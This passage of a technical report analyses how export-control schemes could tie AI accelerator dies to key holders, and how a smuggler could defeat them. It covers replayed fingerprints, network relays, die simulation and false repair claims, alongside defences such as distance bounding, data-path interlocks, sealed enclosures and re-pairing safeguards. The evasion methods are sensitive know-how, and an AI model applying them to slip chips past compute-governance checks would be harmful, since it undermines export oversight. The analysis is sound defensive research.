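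Alpay and Başaran provide better evidence, because they compared two L40s. The average delays differed by only 0.28 cycles, but the patterns across the cores had a correlation of just 0.63, and a classifier separated the two GPUs every time. However, two dies are a very small sample, and the second L40 ran a different driver, which might conceivably number the cores differently.

Alpay and Başaran think the patterns come from both manufacturing variation and disabled cores. Each L40 uses 142 of the 144 cores on its die, and there are at most 10,296 ways to choose the two that are disabled. If that choice accounts for most of the difference between patterns, many dies in a large fleet would look alike.

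Alpay and Alpay combined the map with a location test. For a server containing NVIDIA's B200 GPU, they used 169 stations of RIPE Atlas, a public network for internet measurements. After they discarded one physically impossible reading, the other stations placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. A looser test of another server, with 30 stations, ruled out 9 of 11 and accepted both Reykjavik and the claimed site, Sofia.

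This test locates the server's network connection. The stations timed replies from an open port on the server, and the GPU took no part in them. Alpay and Alpay put the timing results and the latency map in one certificate and argue that the map defeats a relay, because a proxy cannot reproduce the enrolled die's map. The argument would be good if the map had to arrive within the measured time, but their test did not require that. A server at site A could answer the timing messages itself and get the map later from D1 at site B, or from a file.

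### Replaying a recorded map

It would be easier for the smuggler to replay measurements from a file. Before moving D1, the smuggler measures its map and saves the results. At each later check, software at site A sends the saved numbers with a little random variation added. The hashes in the certificate show that nobody has changed the results since the certificate was created, but not that anyone measured D1 that day. Alpay and Alpay's procedure doesn't rule this out, because the verifier sends no fresh challenge.

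The intended users, tenants who rent GPUs, have some protection because they run the measuring program themselves and see its output directly. To deceive them, a dishonest cloud company would have to interfere with the program as it ran. In an export case, the server's owner runs the program and sends the results, so the owner could falsify them without interfering with the program.

The verifier could ask for different memory locations each time, but the maps are too regular for this to help much. Alpay and Başaran's map of one L40 contains 36,352 delays, for 142 cores and 256 locations. They found that a model with only 798 numbers (two for each core, two for each location and two overall constants) explains 98% of the variation. A strict verifier might notice errors in the remaining 2%, but the smuggler could avoid them by recording more locations before D1 left.

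Tee and Happel's seeds are a much better defence against replay if the verifier keeps the list secret. If 260 seeds leaked, enough for weekly checks over five years, a smuggler could run them all on D1 in about 13 minutes before it left site A. Without the list, a smuggler who ran the test on D1 continuously for a month would collect fewer than 900,000 answers. If the seeds were random 64-bit numbers, the chance that those answers covered the next challenge would be about one in 20 trillion.

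### How far a small speed-up reaches

The seeds do not prevent a relay to D1 at site B. The verifier has to detect the extra travel time, and a slow test makes that difficult. Suppose that the test normally takes time *T*, and that the smuggler can shorten it by a fraction *s*. The time saved can hide an extra distance of

*d* = *v* × *s* × *T* / 2

where *v* is the speed of a signal in optical fibre, about 200,000 kilometres per second. For Tee and Happel's test, *T* is 2.9 seconds:

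| Reduction in run time | Time saved | Extra fibre each way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9 ms | 290 km |
| 1% | 29 ms | 2,900 km |
| 7% | 203 ms | 20,300 km |

A saving of 1% would hide the distance from Singapore to much of southern China, and 7% would hide any distance on Earth if the cable took a direct route.

A 1% speedup does not seem hard to achieve. Tee and Happel mention overclocking the GPU and optimising the program. In SAGE, the machine code the researchers generated for their checksum ran about 230% faster than code from NVIDIA's assembler at its highest optimisation setting. A race is a different kind of program, and running it faster might change the order in which the cores finish, so the smuggler might gain less. But nobody has shown that the gain would stay below 1%.

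Run times normally vary, so the verifier has to accept an honest answer that is slightly late. This gives the smuggler some slack even if he cannot speed anything up. Tee and Happel do not report how much their run times varied. SAGE's limit was about 2.3 milliseconds above the average, which would allow a distance of 230 kilometres. This did not matter for SAGE because its checker was in the same server.

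A shorter test would reduce the slack. If the smuggler can save 1% of the time, the test must take no more than 100 milliseconds to keep the slack below 100 kilometres. The verifier could also split the 2.9 seconds into 100 rounds of 29 milliseconds, and send each seed only after receiving the previous answer. A 1% saving would then give only 29 kilometres of slack, because time saved in one round could not make up for a delay in the next. Each round would have to produce enough information to be useful, and starting a program on the GPU might take up a large part of the round.

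The verifier could instead time K1's signature, which is quick, and use the fingerprint only to identify D1. This would remove the slack, but the timed answer would again locate only K1.

### Large fleets, old chips and new drivers

Tee and Happel say their method needs much more testing before anyone relies on it. They tested 24 GPUs, a tiny fraction of the number a regulator would want to track, and they expect a larger fleet to need more fingerprints per GPU, both at enrolment and at each check. The nearest evidence on scale comes from Hohentanner and colleagues, whose classifier recognised a device from a pool of 500 with 70% accuracy. That figure is only a rough guide, because they collected fingerprints through a web browser and because checking one claimed identity is easier than picking one device out of 500.

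Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms in a large fleet. The confidence interval for the better of two runs extends down to 98.5%. If 1.5% of honest checks failed, a weekly check of a million GPUs would produce 15,000 false alarms each time.

A GPU may stay in service for years, but the longest experiments described here lasted 24 days for browser fingerprints and six hours for a latency map. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether their fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes. Laor and Oren also left the effect of elapsed time to future work.

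The GPU's workload can also affect recognition. Alpay and Başaran trained a classifier to recognise individual cores on an idle L40. The classifier's accuracy fell to 8.5% when the GPU was busy, although the average delay for each core had hardly changed. Training it on readings from a busy GPU brought accuracy back to 91.4%. A verifier would therefore have to enrol each die under several conditions or control the conditions during the check.

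A new driver could be more disruptive, because it might change how the GPU translates a program or assigns threads to cores. One update could then make every enrolled fingerprint out of date. Hohentanner and colleagues analysed more than two million fingerprints and found that accuracy stayed stable under various conditions, but there seem to be no published comparisons of the same data-centre GPU die under different drivers.

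The largest unknown is whether somebody can simulate the die. A smuggler could collect D1's answers to many seeds and train a program to predict the rest, as researchers did with arbiter PUFs. The smuggler could also run each new seed on D2 to find the part of the answer that all dies of the model share, and then predict only how D1 differs. A simulation that was accurate and fast enough to meet the time limit would serve the smuggler as well as a copied key, even though D1 contains no key.

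Tee and Happel tested no attack of this kind and expect several rounds of attack and redesign to be necessary. They developed the test mainly by trial and error because NVIDIA does not publish enough detail about how its GPUs work, so no theory shows how hard prediction would be. They suggest using many different fingerprint tests, including some that attackers have not seen. The manufacturer would have to run these secret tests on every die before sale, because the verifier can check only answers it has on record.

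### What enrolment would cost

With eight runs of 2.9 seconds, enrolling one seed takes about 23 seconds. The verifier needs a new seed for every check, so the cost depends mostly on how often it checks. For five years of checks, the figures would be:

| Frequency | Seeds per die | Time per die | Time for a million dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 60 | 23 minutes | 390,000 hours |
| Weekly | 260 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 million hours |
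| Daily | 1,825 | 11.8 hours | 11.8 million hours |

If an hour of GPU time cost $2, enrolment for weekly checks would cost a little over $3 per die, which is trivial compared with the price of the GPU. Enrolment would also keep about 190 test positions busy for a year. Enrolling at three temperatures would triple both figures. The manufacturer might save some of this time by combining enrolment with the tests it already runs before shipping.

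A latency map takes far less time to enrol. Alpay and Alpay took about 2.5 seconds to map a B200 completely, so a million dies would take about 700 hours. Enrolment is faster because it records only a single answer, but this also lets a smuggler replay that answer.

The software is easy to distribute for dies already sold, but the owner could enrol D2 in D1's place, as with a PUF. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the test at the rack, and a replacement die would need enrolling from scratch. All the GPUs at a site could run the test at once, so in under two hours an inspector could in principle enrol the whole site for five years of weekly checks.

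## Proving that the paired parts are still side by side

A smuggler needs someone's authority to approve a false repair, and has to extract a secret to copy it. A relay, however, only requires replacing a few centimetres of board wiring with a network link, and every cryptographic binding described so far still passes over that link.

### Why authentication cannot rule out a relay

A better authentication protocol would not help as long as four premises hold:

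1. K1 learns about D1 only from the messages that reach K1's pins.
2. The smuggler controls the wires between the chips and can connect them to a network.
3. The network can carry every message without changing it.
4. K1's decision depends on what the messages contain and on K1's own secrets and random numbers, but not on when the messages arrive.

Premises 2 and 3 mean that K1 can receive the same messages from a distant D1 as from a D1 on the same board. Premises 1 and 4 mean that the same messages lead to the same decision. Any protocol that accepts the intact Board 1 therefore accepts the relay too. Encryption and mutual authentication change the messages, but the network carries the changed messages equally well.

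A defence has to make one of the premises false. K1 can time the replies, a designer can route more data between the parts than a network can carry, or an enclosure can keep the smuggler away from the wires.

If both parties are inside one processor, there are no wires to reach, which is why *PRA-TLS* can detect a relay with cryptography alone.

Other recent work on rented servers relies on the building's operator, who in the running case is the smuggler. *Proof of Cloud* assumes that the cloud company issues the TPM's certificate. *TEE Anchor* considers an attacker who gets genuine evidence from a machine at hand and presents it with a certificate chain that an organisation published for its own machines. Its remedy is for the organisation to endorse each of its machines, but it excludes attackers with physical access to those machines.

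### Timing the wires between the chips

Distance bounding applies the landmark's method to the board. K1 sends D1 a challenge, measures how long the answer takes, and rejects a late one. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) traces the idea to Brands and Chaum, who introduced it in 1994 against relay attacks, which also threaten contactless payment cards and wireless car keys. If D1 needs time *t*<sub>max</sub> to answer and may be at most *d*<sub>max</sub> away, K1 accepts a reply time *t* only if

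*t* ≤ *t*<sub>max</sub> + 2*d*<sub>max</sub> / *c*

Any slack in the round-trip time limit lets the smuggler move the chips apart. At the speed of light in fibre, one microsecond of slack permits about 100 metres of cable between them.

A protocol by Hancke and Kuhn keeps the timed step short by doing the cryptography beforehand. K1 and D1 exchange random numbers and use their shared key to compute two secret strings of bits. In each timed round, K1 sends one random bit. D1 then looks up its reply, which takes almost no time, sending the next bit of the first string if K1 sent 0 or of the second string if K1 sent 1.

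A relay that cannot meet the limit has to guess. Equipment at site A could query D1 in advance with a guessed challenge. The guess is right half the time, and when it is wrong, the equipment can still guess the correct answer half the time, so it passes each round with probability 3/4. The chance of passing all 64 rounds is (3/4)<sup>64</sup>, or about one in 100 million.

The result combines neatly with the remote location check, because

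distance(landmark, D1) ≤ distance(landmark, K1) + distance(K1, D1)

If the landmark's measurement places K1 within 900 kilometres of the landmark, and K1's measurement places D1 within 20 kilometres of K1, then D1 is within 920 kilometres of the landmark. K1 can answer the landmark immediately, time D1 separately, and afterwards send the result with a signature that also covers the verifier's random number, so the exchange between the chips adds no time to the landmark's measurement.

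Export control also needs a much less precise distance bound than a payment terminal does. A D1 in the next rack does not violate export rules, so a bound of tens of kilometres would be enough at most sites.

### Timing a TPM's quotes

Fink, Sherman and colleagues (2011), in *Catching the Cuckoo*, applied timing to a public kiosk. In their scenario, an attacker takes the real kiosk away and leaves an imposter that forwards challenges to it, much as a decoy at site A would forward them to D1. The user's smart card knows the real TPM's public key and tests the machine in three steps:

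1. The card sends a random number, and the TPM returns a signed reading of its internal clock.
2. The card requests a fixed number of quotes, each with a new random number.
3. The TPM signs a second clock reading. The card checks the signatures and compares the elapsed time with earlier measurements of an honest kiosk.

Each experimental run consisted of 200 exchanges and took about 149 seconds on a Dell desktop with an STMicroelectronics TPM, or roughly 0.74 seconds per quote. From the variation between runs, Fink and colleagues calculated that the card could detect an extra delay of 0.82 milliseconds over a whole run. To go undetected, a relay would have to move 1.5 megabytes within that time, which requires a 14.8-gigabit link. They judged that wireless equipment could not reach this speed and that an attacker would therefore need a visible cable.

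Data centres commonly use fibre of that capacity, but distance would still be a problem for the smuggler. Dividing 0.82 milliseconds among 200 exchanges leaves 4.1 microseconds for each, enough for a round trip over only 410 metres of fibre.

That figure is too optimistic because the calculation used only the largest cluster of run times. In the paper's printed sample, 351 TPM runs were in the main cluster and 45 were in another that was 4 milliseconds slower, so a limit of 0.82 milliseconds would have rejected those 45 legitimate runs. The smart cards' run times varied more, splitting almost evenly between two clusters 0.6 seconds apart. A limit that accepted both clusters would allow 3 milliseconds per exchange, enough for 300 kilometres of fibre. Fink and colleagues expected false alarms and had not yet tested the complete path from card to TPM.

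### ProximiTEE

*ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) presents a complete prototype for Intel's SGX enclaves. A small trusted device plugs into the computer's USB port and serves as K1. It checks the enclave's attestation, opens an encrypted channel to it and sends a random number *r*. The enclave returns *r* + 1 through the channel. The device repeats this exchange 50 times and accepts if at least 30% of the replies arrive within 186 microseconds.

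Puddu's doctoral thesis reports 20 million timed rounds on three computers. Local replies averaged 185 microseconds. For the relay, the team connected a second computer by a one-metre Ethernet cable, let it answer without any computing time, and halved the measured network delay to imitate faster equipment. Relayed replies still averaged 264 microseconds. With the chosen settings, an honest computer failed the whole test about once in 43 million attempts, and the simulated relay's chance of passing was 3.55 × 10<sup>−34</sup>.

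After the first test, the device keeps checking about 83 times a second. It stops forwarding data after one reply that takes 205 microseconds or more, and ends the connection after two such replies in the same window. Puddu expects false alarms to cause about two minutes of downtime in ten years. Continuous checks also address the noon problem, in which someone removes D1 after it has authenticated itself at start-up.

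The tiny probability for the relay holds only if the attacker cannot touch the computer to install a faster network card, which a smuggler can do. Puddu notes that InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, can have delays as low as 7 microseconds, and that the prototype cannot stop every relay between neighbouring servers. Distance still adds delay, however fast the card is. Even if all the equipment worked instantly, a reply within 186 microseconds could have crossed at most 19 kilometres of fibre each way, or 28 kilometres at the full speed of light.

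Timing does not expose a copied secret, because a nearby copy answers promptly. Puddu considers an attacker who uses a key leaked from another SGX processor to imitate an enclave on the local machine. The proposed defence is to boot the computer once from the USB device into a minimal operating system that gives one particular processor a secret. The owner confirms the setup by pressing a button on the device. This relies on an honest owner, so for K1 and D1 the factory would have to do the equivalent.

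### Which links are steady enough?

Chakraborty and colleagues, who put a TPM on a phone's SIM card, considered distance bounding as another way to tie the card to the phone. The card sends a 64-bit random number to the phone's first start-up code, which signs the number in reply. In 30 trials, the reply took between 563 and 894 microseconds. With a limit of 721 microseconds, 83% of honest replies would pass, and nearly every honest phone would pass at least 14 rounds out of 30.

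A relay could add up to 158 microseconds, the difference between the limit and the fastest answer. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that relay attacks are feasible, which is right for a phone whose attacker may be in the same building. For an export check, that delay allows a round trip over only about 16 kilometres of fibre.

They also timed an ordinary Infineon TPM, running each command 50 times. Short commands took about 21 milliseconds on a laptop and 41 to 63 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. Their confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.4 to 0.6 milliseconds on the laptop and 3 to 9 on the Raspberry Pi. Both used the same TPM model, so much of the variation presumably came from the connection and the surrounding software.

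The table converts these times into lengths of fibre between the chips. For the TPMs, the third column uses one standard deviation of a single exchange. For the others, it uses the gap between the time limit and the fastest honest reply.

| Timed exchange | Usual time or limit | Distance that variation can hide | Distance if all equipment were instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM command, Raspberry Pi | 41–63 ms | 270–930 km | 4,100–6,300 km |
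| TPM command, laptop | 21 ms | 40–60 km | 2,100 km |
| Phone processor signing for a SIM card | 721 µs | 16 km | 72 km |
| SGX enclave replying over USB | 186 µs | 4 km | 19 km |
| FPGA connected by PCIe | 1 µs | Not reported | 100 m |

A verifier can reduce random variation by repeating the exchange. Averaging 100 rounds cuts the variation to a tenth of that in a single round, but it does not remove a relay's delay, which is present in every round. Averaging does not help if the smuggler finds a way to make the chip answer faster. The last column is the safer guide because its figures do not depend on how fast the chips can work.

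Puddu rejects TPMs for distance bounding because their delays are too long. That is a fair objection when the TPM has to give the timed answer, but on Board 1, D1 answers and K1 only has to send a challenge and read a clock. Even the slow I2C bus could be good enough. Sending eight bytes each way at 400 kilobits per second takes 360 microseconds, which limits D1 to within 36 kilometres of fibre from K1 if D1 answers quickly.

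K1's clock also needs protection. A SIM card gets its clock signal from the phone, and Chakraborty and colleagues warn that pausing the signal could distort the card's time measurements, though the card can be set to forbid pausing. K1 would have the same weakness if it depended on the board's clock, so it should keep time with an oscillator inside its own package.

Distance bounding therefore looks practical at the scale of national borders, and it would cost much less than new packaging. It needs a fast response circuit or firmware routine in D1 and new firmware in K1. There seem to be no published trials between a data-centre GPU and its external root of trust, so it is unknown how consistent a busy GPU's response times would be.

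### A key holder in the data path

The accelerator's working data usually doesn't pass through K1, so a relay between separated chips has to carry only K1's short messages. If that data had to pass through K1, a smuggler who separated the chips would have to relay all of it between sites.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a component of this kind, called an Interlock. It is part of FlexHEG, a design in which a small "guarantee processor" checks how an AI chip is used. Data and instructions would enter the accelerator only through the Interlock, which could also encrypt whatever leaves. The smuggler could not use a separate network link at site B to bypass the Interlock without altering the hardware.

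The burden on a relay depends on which path the Interlock occupies. Petrie and Aarne give these approximate capacities, mostly for an H100. The last column shows how many 800-gigabit connections would carry the full traffic of one GPU, allowing for the fact that the PCIe and NVLink figures count both directions together:

| Path | Capacity | Connections per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Network interface | 100 GB/s | 1 |
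| PCIe, to the rest of the server | 128 GB/s | 1 |
| NVLink, to other GPUs | 900 GB/s | 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB/s | 30 |

A smuggler with 1,000 GPUs would need about 4,500 such connections for the NVLink traffic alone. The memory path would be even harder to extend, but a part on that path has to sit beside the die or inside its package, so it would hardly be a separate key holder.

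The smuggler needs to carry only the traffic the work requires, which may be far below these capacities. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss clusters with fast internal connections and a deliberately slow external one. The slow connection could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but would be too slow for a cluster to join a distributed training run. An Interlock at the network interface would likewise hinder a smuggler who wanted to train large models across many servers, but do little against one who ran finished models within a single server.

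The die must also be unable to work without the Interlock. Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface because other companies can replace it, as Amazon does in its own version of NVIDIA's NVL72 racks. A smuggler could also replace it with an ordinary part, and D1 would work normally. Preventing this would require either changing D1 so that it accepts only data K1 has authenticated, or enclosing the connection so that nobody can reach it.

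Authentication at these speeds takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of its computing power for PCIe, 3% for NVLink and 11% for memory. Dedicated circuits could do this work, but faster GPUs would need faster circuits. A key holder outside the data path could stay the same for several GPU generations.

### Sealing both parts in one enclosure

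An enclosure keeps the smuggler from controlling the wires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed case that contains the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If somebody tries to open the case, a detection system erases the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs claims. It can also permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing many tiny fuses. The detection system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

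In the running example, K1 and D1 would be inside the same enclosure. The smuggler could still cut D1 out, and D1 might still work if the designers had chosen only to erase keys. But K1 could no longer respond from site A, so the verifier would see that a board had stopped responding and could send an inspector.

The case can detect an intrusion by continuously measuring the electrical properties of a fine conductor that runs back and forth through its walls. This needs a battery, because the case must also protect itself while unplugged. The case can instead derive the key from the physical properties of its walls, as a PUF derives one from transistors, so that damage to the walls destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key this way might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless active sensors help. A simpler tamper-evident case only records that somebody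 opened it. K1 would still answer after the case was opened, so the verifier would have to send inspectors to look at the cases.

Small sealed devices of this kind already protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest physical security rating under FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers have broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. A commercial smuggler who has to open thousands of enclosures without losing the keys faces a harder problem than an intelligence agency that needs to open one.

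The published development times are estimates for different amounts of work:

| Work | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing methods into a tamper-evident case | 2–10 person-years, ready to deploy in 1–3 years |
| Design an open guarantee processor | 10–40 person-years |
| Deploy the full system, if it fits existing hardware easily | 2–4 years |
| Build it into new accelerators and wait for them to displace old ones | 3.7–7.9 years |

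Petrie and Aarne estimate that a large outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Much of that would pay for software that checks what the chips compute, which a location check does not need. They do not estimate the cost of each enclosure, but guess that a 1–2% cost increase would typically be a significant burden, with the threshold rising to 5% if regulations required the system. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and think one version could be designed and tested in less than two years, then fitted to existing chips.

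Two years after that estimate, there seem to be no public results from testing a sealed enclosure on a data-centre GPU. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures as an open problem, and notes that many of the technologies it reviews had yet to be built or stress-tested. TamperSec, the company behind the GPU fingerprint test, is developing enclosures, so private tests may exist.

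### Cooling, false alarms and servicing

A bank's security module produces little heat, but NVIDIA's B200 can produce 1,200 watts. If the case wall is between the chip and its cooler, the wall must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside the case, air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and every opening is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam, which blocks any straight path. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the case could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. They do not report testing either arrangement with a GPU.

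False alarms are a more serious objection if the case destroys something when it reacts. Petrie and Aarne want them to be rare but do not set a numerical target. Suppose one case in a thousand reacted wrongly each year, perhaps because of vibration or a failing sensor. A fleet of a million GPUs would then lose 1,000 identities a year, or 1,000 working GPUs if the response also disabled the chip. Erasing the key seems sufficient for a location check, and it would leave the GPU working after a false alarm.

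Servicing is a reason to keep cases small, because a case with more hardware in it is more likely to need opening for repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Not all of these would have required opening a case. But if each GPU had a 5% chance of needing internal work in a given year, a case of eight would have a 34% chance of needing to be opened that year, and a sealed rack of 72 would have a 98% chance.

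A sealed rack is easier to design because it does not have to fit closely around the chips, and it leaves more room for cooling. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare GPUs so that the rack could stay sealed if a few failed. This suits racks in which every GPU connects through central switches, but it works less well for Google's processors because they connect in a grid, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

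## What repair and replacement do to a binding

Technicians in a large data centre replace failed parts every day. If a binding treated every new part as evidence of smuggling, false alarms would overwhelm the verifier, but accepting any new part would make the binding useless. How serious this problem is depends on how often parts fail and which ones technicians replace.

### How many GPUs need replacing?

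Companies publish figures for interrupted training runs much more often than for replaced parts. A fault in one GPU can stop a run, yet the same GPU may work after a restart. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures.

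Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which had 17 failure events in 55 days of 2025. At that rate, 100 GPUs would have about 22 events a year. Ten of the 17 events came with an NVIDIA error code. The listed remedies for those codes are restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. None is a part replacement, although a recurring fault may still lead to one.

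*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Faults in the GPU's memory, computing circuits or thermal parts caused 214 of the 678 interruptions it lists. At these rates, if each server holds eight GPUs, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 10,500 interruptions a year, including about 3,300 caused by GPU faults.

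Memory accounted for 155 of those 214. High-bandwidth memory sits inside the GPU's package, so a technician who replaces it also removes a compute die that may still work.

These sources give very different estimates for a fleet of 100,000 GPUs:

| Basis | GPUs replaced per year |
|---|---|
| Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run, if every GPU or memory fault led to a replacement | 9,000 |
| Meta's later job, on the same assumption | 3,300 |
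| NVIDIA's warranty claims in late 2025, if their share of sales equalled the yearly share of GPUs replaced | 900 |

The first row uses the 9% annual rate that Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolated from 54 days of training. That rate is probably too high for replacements, because it counts faults that a restart might have fixed. The last row uses a figure from Warranty Week (2026), a newsletter about warranty costs, which reports that NVIDIA's claims rose from 0.17% of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth. That figure is a share of sales revenue, not of GPUs, and fast-growing sales keep it low because most claims concern GPUs sold earlier.

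*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, counting all kinds of parts. Many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers, a fleet of 12,500 eight-GPU servers would have 3,000 to 7,500 hardware failures a year.

The calculations below use 3,300 replaced GPUs a year, or 3.3%, because that figure comes from the more recent of Meta's two jobs. The true number could easily be a third of that.

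### What technicians swap

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google diagnoses faults in machines with more than 100 replaceable units each. For a suspected processor fault, the technician first removes and reconnects the part, then swaps it, and finally swaps the motherboard. The machine goes back through hours of tests after each attempt.

Whether a repair breaks a pair depends on whether K1 and D1 are in the same replaceable unit. In a server built around NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX H100 or H200 system, they may well be in different units. Lenovo's *SR680a V3 Hardware Maintenance Guide* has separate procedures for replacing a single GPU with its heat sink, the baseboard that carries the GPUs, the card with the GPUs' management controller, and the server's system board.

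The newer GB200-NVL4 tray has a board with four GPUs. Lenovo's *Replace components in the tray (Trained technician only)* lists separate replacements for that board, the management controller module, the host board, the card that normally holds the BMC, and the TPM. In the larger GB300 NVL72 rack, the smallest unit with GPUs that Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* covers is a whole compute tray.

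For 3,300 failed GPUs a year, the position of the key holder makes a large difference:

| Position of the key holder | Unit replaced | New pairings on site per year |
|---|---|---|
| On the GPU's own module | GPU module | None |
| Elsewhere in the server, one for eight GPUs | GPU module | 3,300, plus eight for every key holder replaced |
| On a tray with four GPUs | Whole tray | None |

In the middle row, if 2% of the 12,500 key holders also failed each year, that would add 2,000 pairings, for a total of 5,300 a year, or about 15 a day. The 2% is only an illustration, since there seem to be no published failure rates for these chips.

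In the other two rows, the maker pairs the parts at the factory, and the verifier only has to replace one registered pair with another. A designer who wants few re-pairings should therefore put K1 on the smallest unit that technicians replace together with D1. But replacing whole trays removes three healthy GPUs with each failed one. Up to 13,200 GPUs would therefore move each year, and some would presumably reappear at other customers' sites after the maker repaired their trays.

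### Three repairs

Suppose that Board 1 needs an honest repair. The replacement for D1 is D3, to distinguish it from the decoy D2, and the replacement for K1 is K2. The work depends on the binding:

| Binding | D3 replaces D1 | K2 replaces K1 | A new board replaces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing record | Amend the record | Amend the record | Register the new board's record |
| Shared pairing key | Put a new key in K1 and D3 | Give K2 a key that D1 also holds | Register the new board; the factory has installed the key |
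| PUF link | Enrol K1 and D3, using a new PUF value in K1 | Enrol K2 and D1, using a new PUF value in D1 | Register the new board; the factory has enrolled the chips |
| Joint attestation | Create a new signing key in K1 and amend the record | Create a signing key in K2 and amend the record | Register the new board's record |
| Die fingerprint | Enrol D3 | Nothing, if the verifier does the comparison | Register the new board and D3's fingerprint |

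A shared pairing key causes the most trouble when the key holder fails. If D1 can release the key only once, at assembly, it cannot share a key with the replacement, K2, and a fault in a part that costs a few dollars leaves an expensive GPU unable to prove its identity. Public keys avoid this problem because K2 needs only D1's public key.

Joint attestation handles the same repair more gracefully, because it has no pairing step. Only the record and the location-check key need attention.

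Owners of current machines are not used to pairing a replacement chip with the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement*, which gives the procedure for DGX H100 and H200 servers, covers disk encryption, the physical swap and a final health check, but does not include a step that pairs the new TPM with the GPUs or the motherboard. A binding would add such a step, and someone would need the authority to complete it.

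### Why re-pairing is the weak point

Every binding in the table needs some operation that makes K1 and D3 a valid pair, and the same operation can do this for K1 and the decoy D2. The smuggler moves D1 to site B, reports that it has failed, and asks for approval of D2 as its replacement. Cryptography can prove that D2 is genuine, that it is connected to K1 and that the right authority signed the new record, but it cannot prove that D1 was broken.

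Ordinary failures also produce cheap decoys. A GPU with failed memory is worth far less than a working one, but the circuits that prove its identity may still work. Meta's figures suggest that such GPUs are common.

False repairs are easier to repeat than the other remaining attacks. Copying a secret takes laboratory work on each die, and a relay has to run for as long as the checks continue. But a smuggler who obtains the authority's signing key, or bribes someone who can use it, can legitimise any number of decoys, each of which passes every later check without further effort.

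Honest errors make false repairs harder to spot. Wen and colleagues mention that Google's repair data contains some wrongly recorded actions. If technicians misreported 1% of 3,300 replacements a year, 33 boards would look as if somebody had diverted a GPU. A verifier should also not be quick to conclude that an unresponsive GPU has failed or been removed. When several GPUs in one machine were missing, Google's system recommended repairs to the PCIe connections in 76.3% of cases and to the GPUs in 8.5%.

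### Who may approve a new pair?

The safest policy is to let no one re-bind a key holder. Dell warns that its plug-in TPM becomes cryptographically bound to one system board when a technician installs it. Removing the TPM breaks the binding, and the module will not work again on that board or any other. Dell can accept this because a TPM is cheap and a new board can have a new one. Applied to D1, the same rule would mean scrapping a GPU whenever its key holder failed.

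A one-sided rule would cost less. K1 could accept only D1 for life, while D1 remained free to work with a new key holder. Even a corrupt authority could not then pair K1 with D2. But the smuggler could still claim that both parts had failed and ask the verifier to accept K2 and D2 instead. Permanent pairing removes the dangerous re-pairing command from the chip, but someone must still decide which new pairs to admit to the registry.

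The maker is a natural candidate to sign the new record. Owners of a DGX GB200 must get an RMA number from NVIDIA before returning a part, and may install only replacements that NVIDIA supplies. NVIDIA therefore already knows about each official repair and could sign the record when it dispatches D3. Few people would need access to the signing key. However, a maker has little to gain from challenging a good customer's repair claim. CSET wants an independent party to run the landmark servers for a similar reason. The scheme would also fail if the maker went out of business.

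Authorised workshops could respond faster than the maker and serve owners who don't want to depend on it, but each workshop with its own approval key is another target. If each of 200 workshops independently had a 1% chance per year of losing control of its key, there would be an 87% chance of at least one such loss in a given year. The registry should therefore let each workshop approve repairs only for its own customers, so that one stolen key does not expose the whole fleet.

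Leaving approval to the owner is the most convenient option, and some servers work this way. An HPE service notice describes a binding between a server's host board and the separate card that contains its BMC. After replacing the host board, a technician uses the BMC's login credentials to complete the binding. If the credentials are not available, an HPE engineer replaces the board and leaves instructions for completing the binding later.

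That is sensible protection against outsiders, but it provides almost none if the owner is the smuggler. Intel's procedure for multi-socket servers has the same limitation.

HPE's notice also shows that a service department under pressure will go ahead with the repair and do the security step when it can. A tracking scheme should therefore give a repaired board a short provisional status. Otherwise, owners will push for exceptions.

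### Safeguards for an honest repair

A cautious re-pairing procedure might work like this:

1. The operator reports that D1 has failed, and the registry suspends the pair K1 and D1.
2. The maker sends D3 and registers its public key for that site.
3. A technician installs D3. K1 and D3 both answer a fresh challenge, and K1 passes a timed location check.
4. The operator returns D1. The maker identifies it and permanently retires its key.
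5. The maker and a second approver sign the new pair, and the registry activates it.

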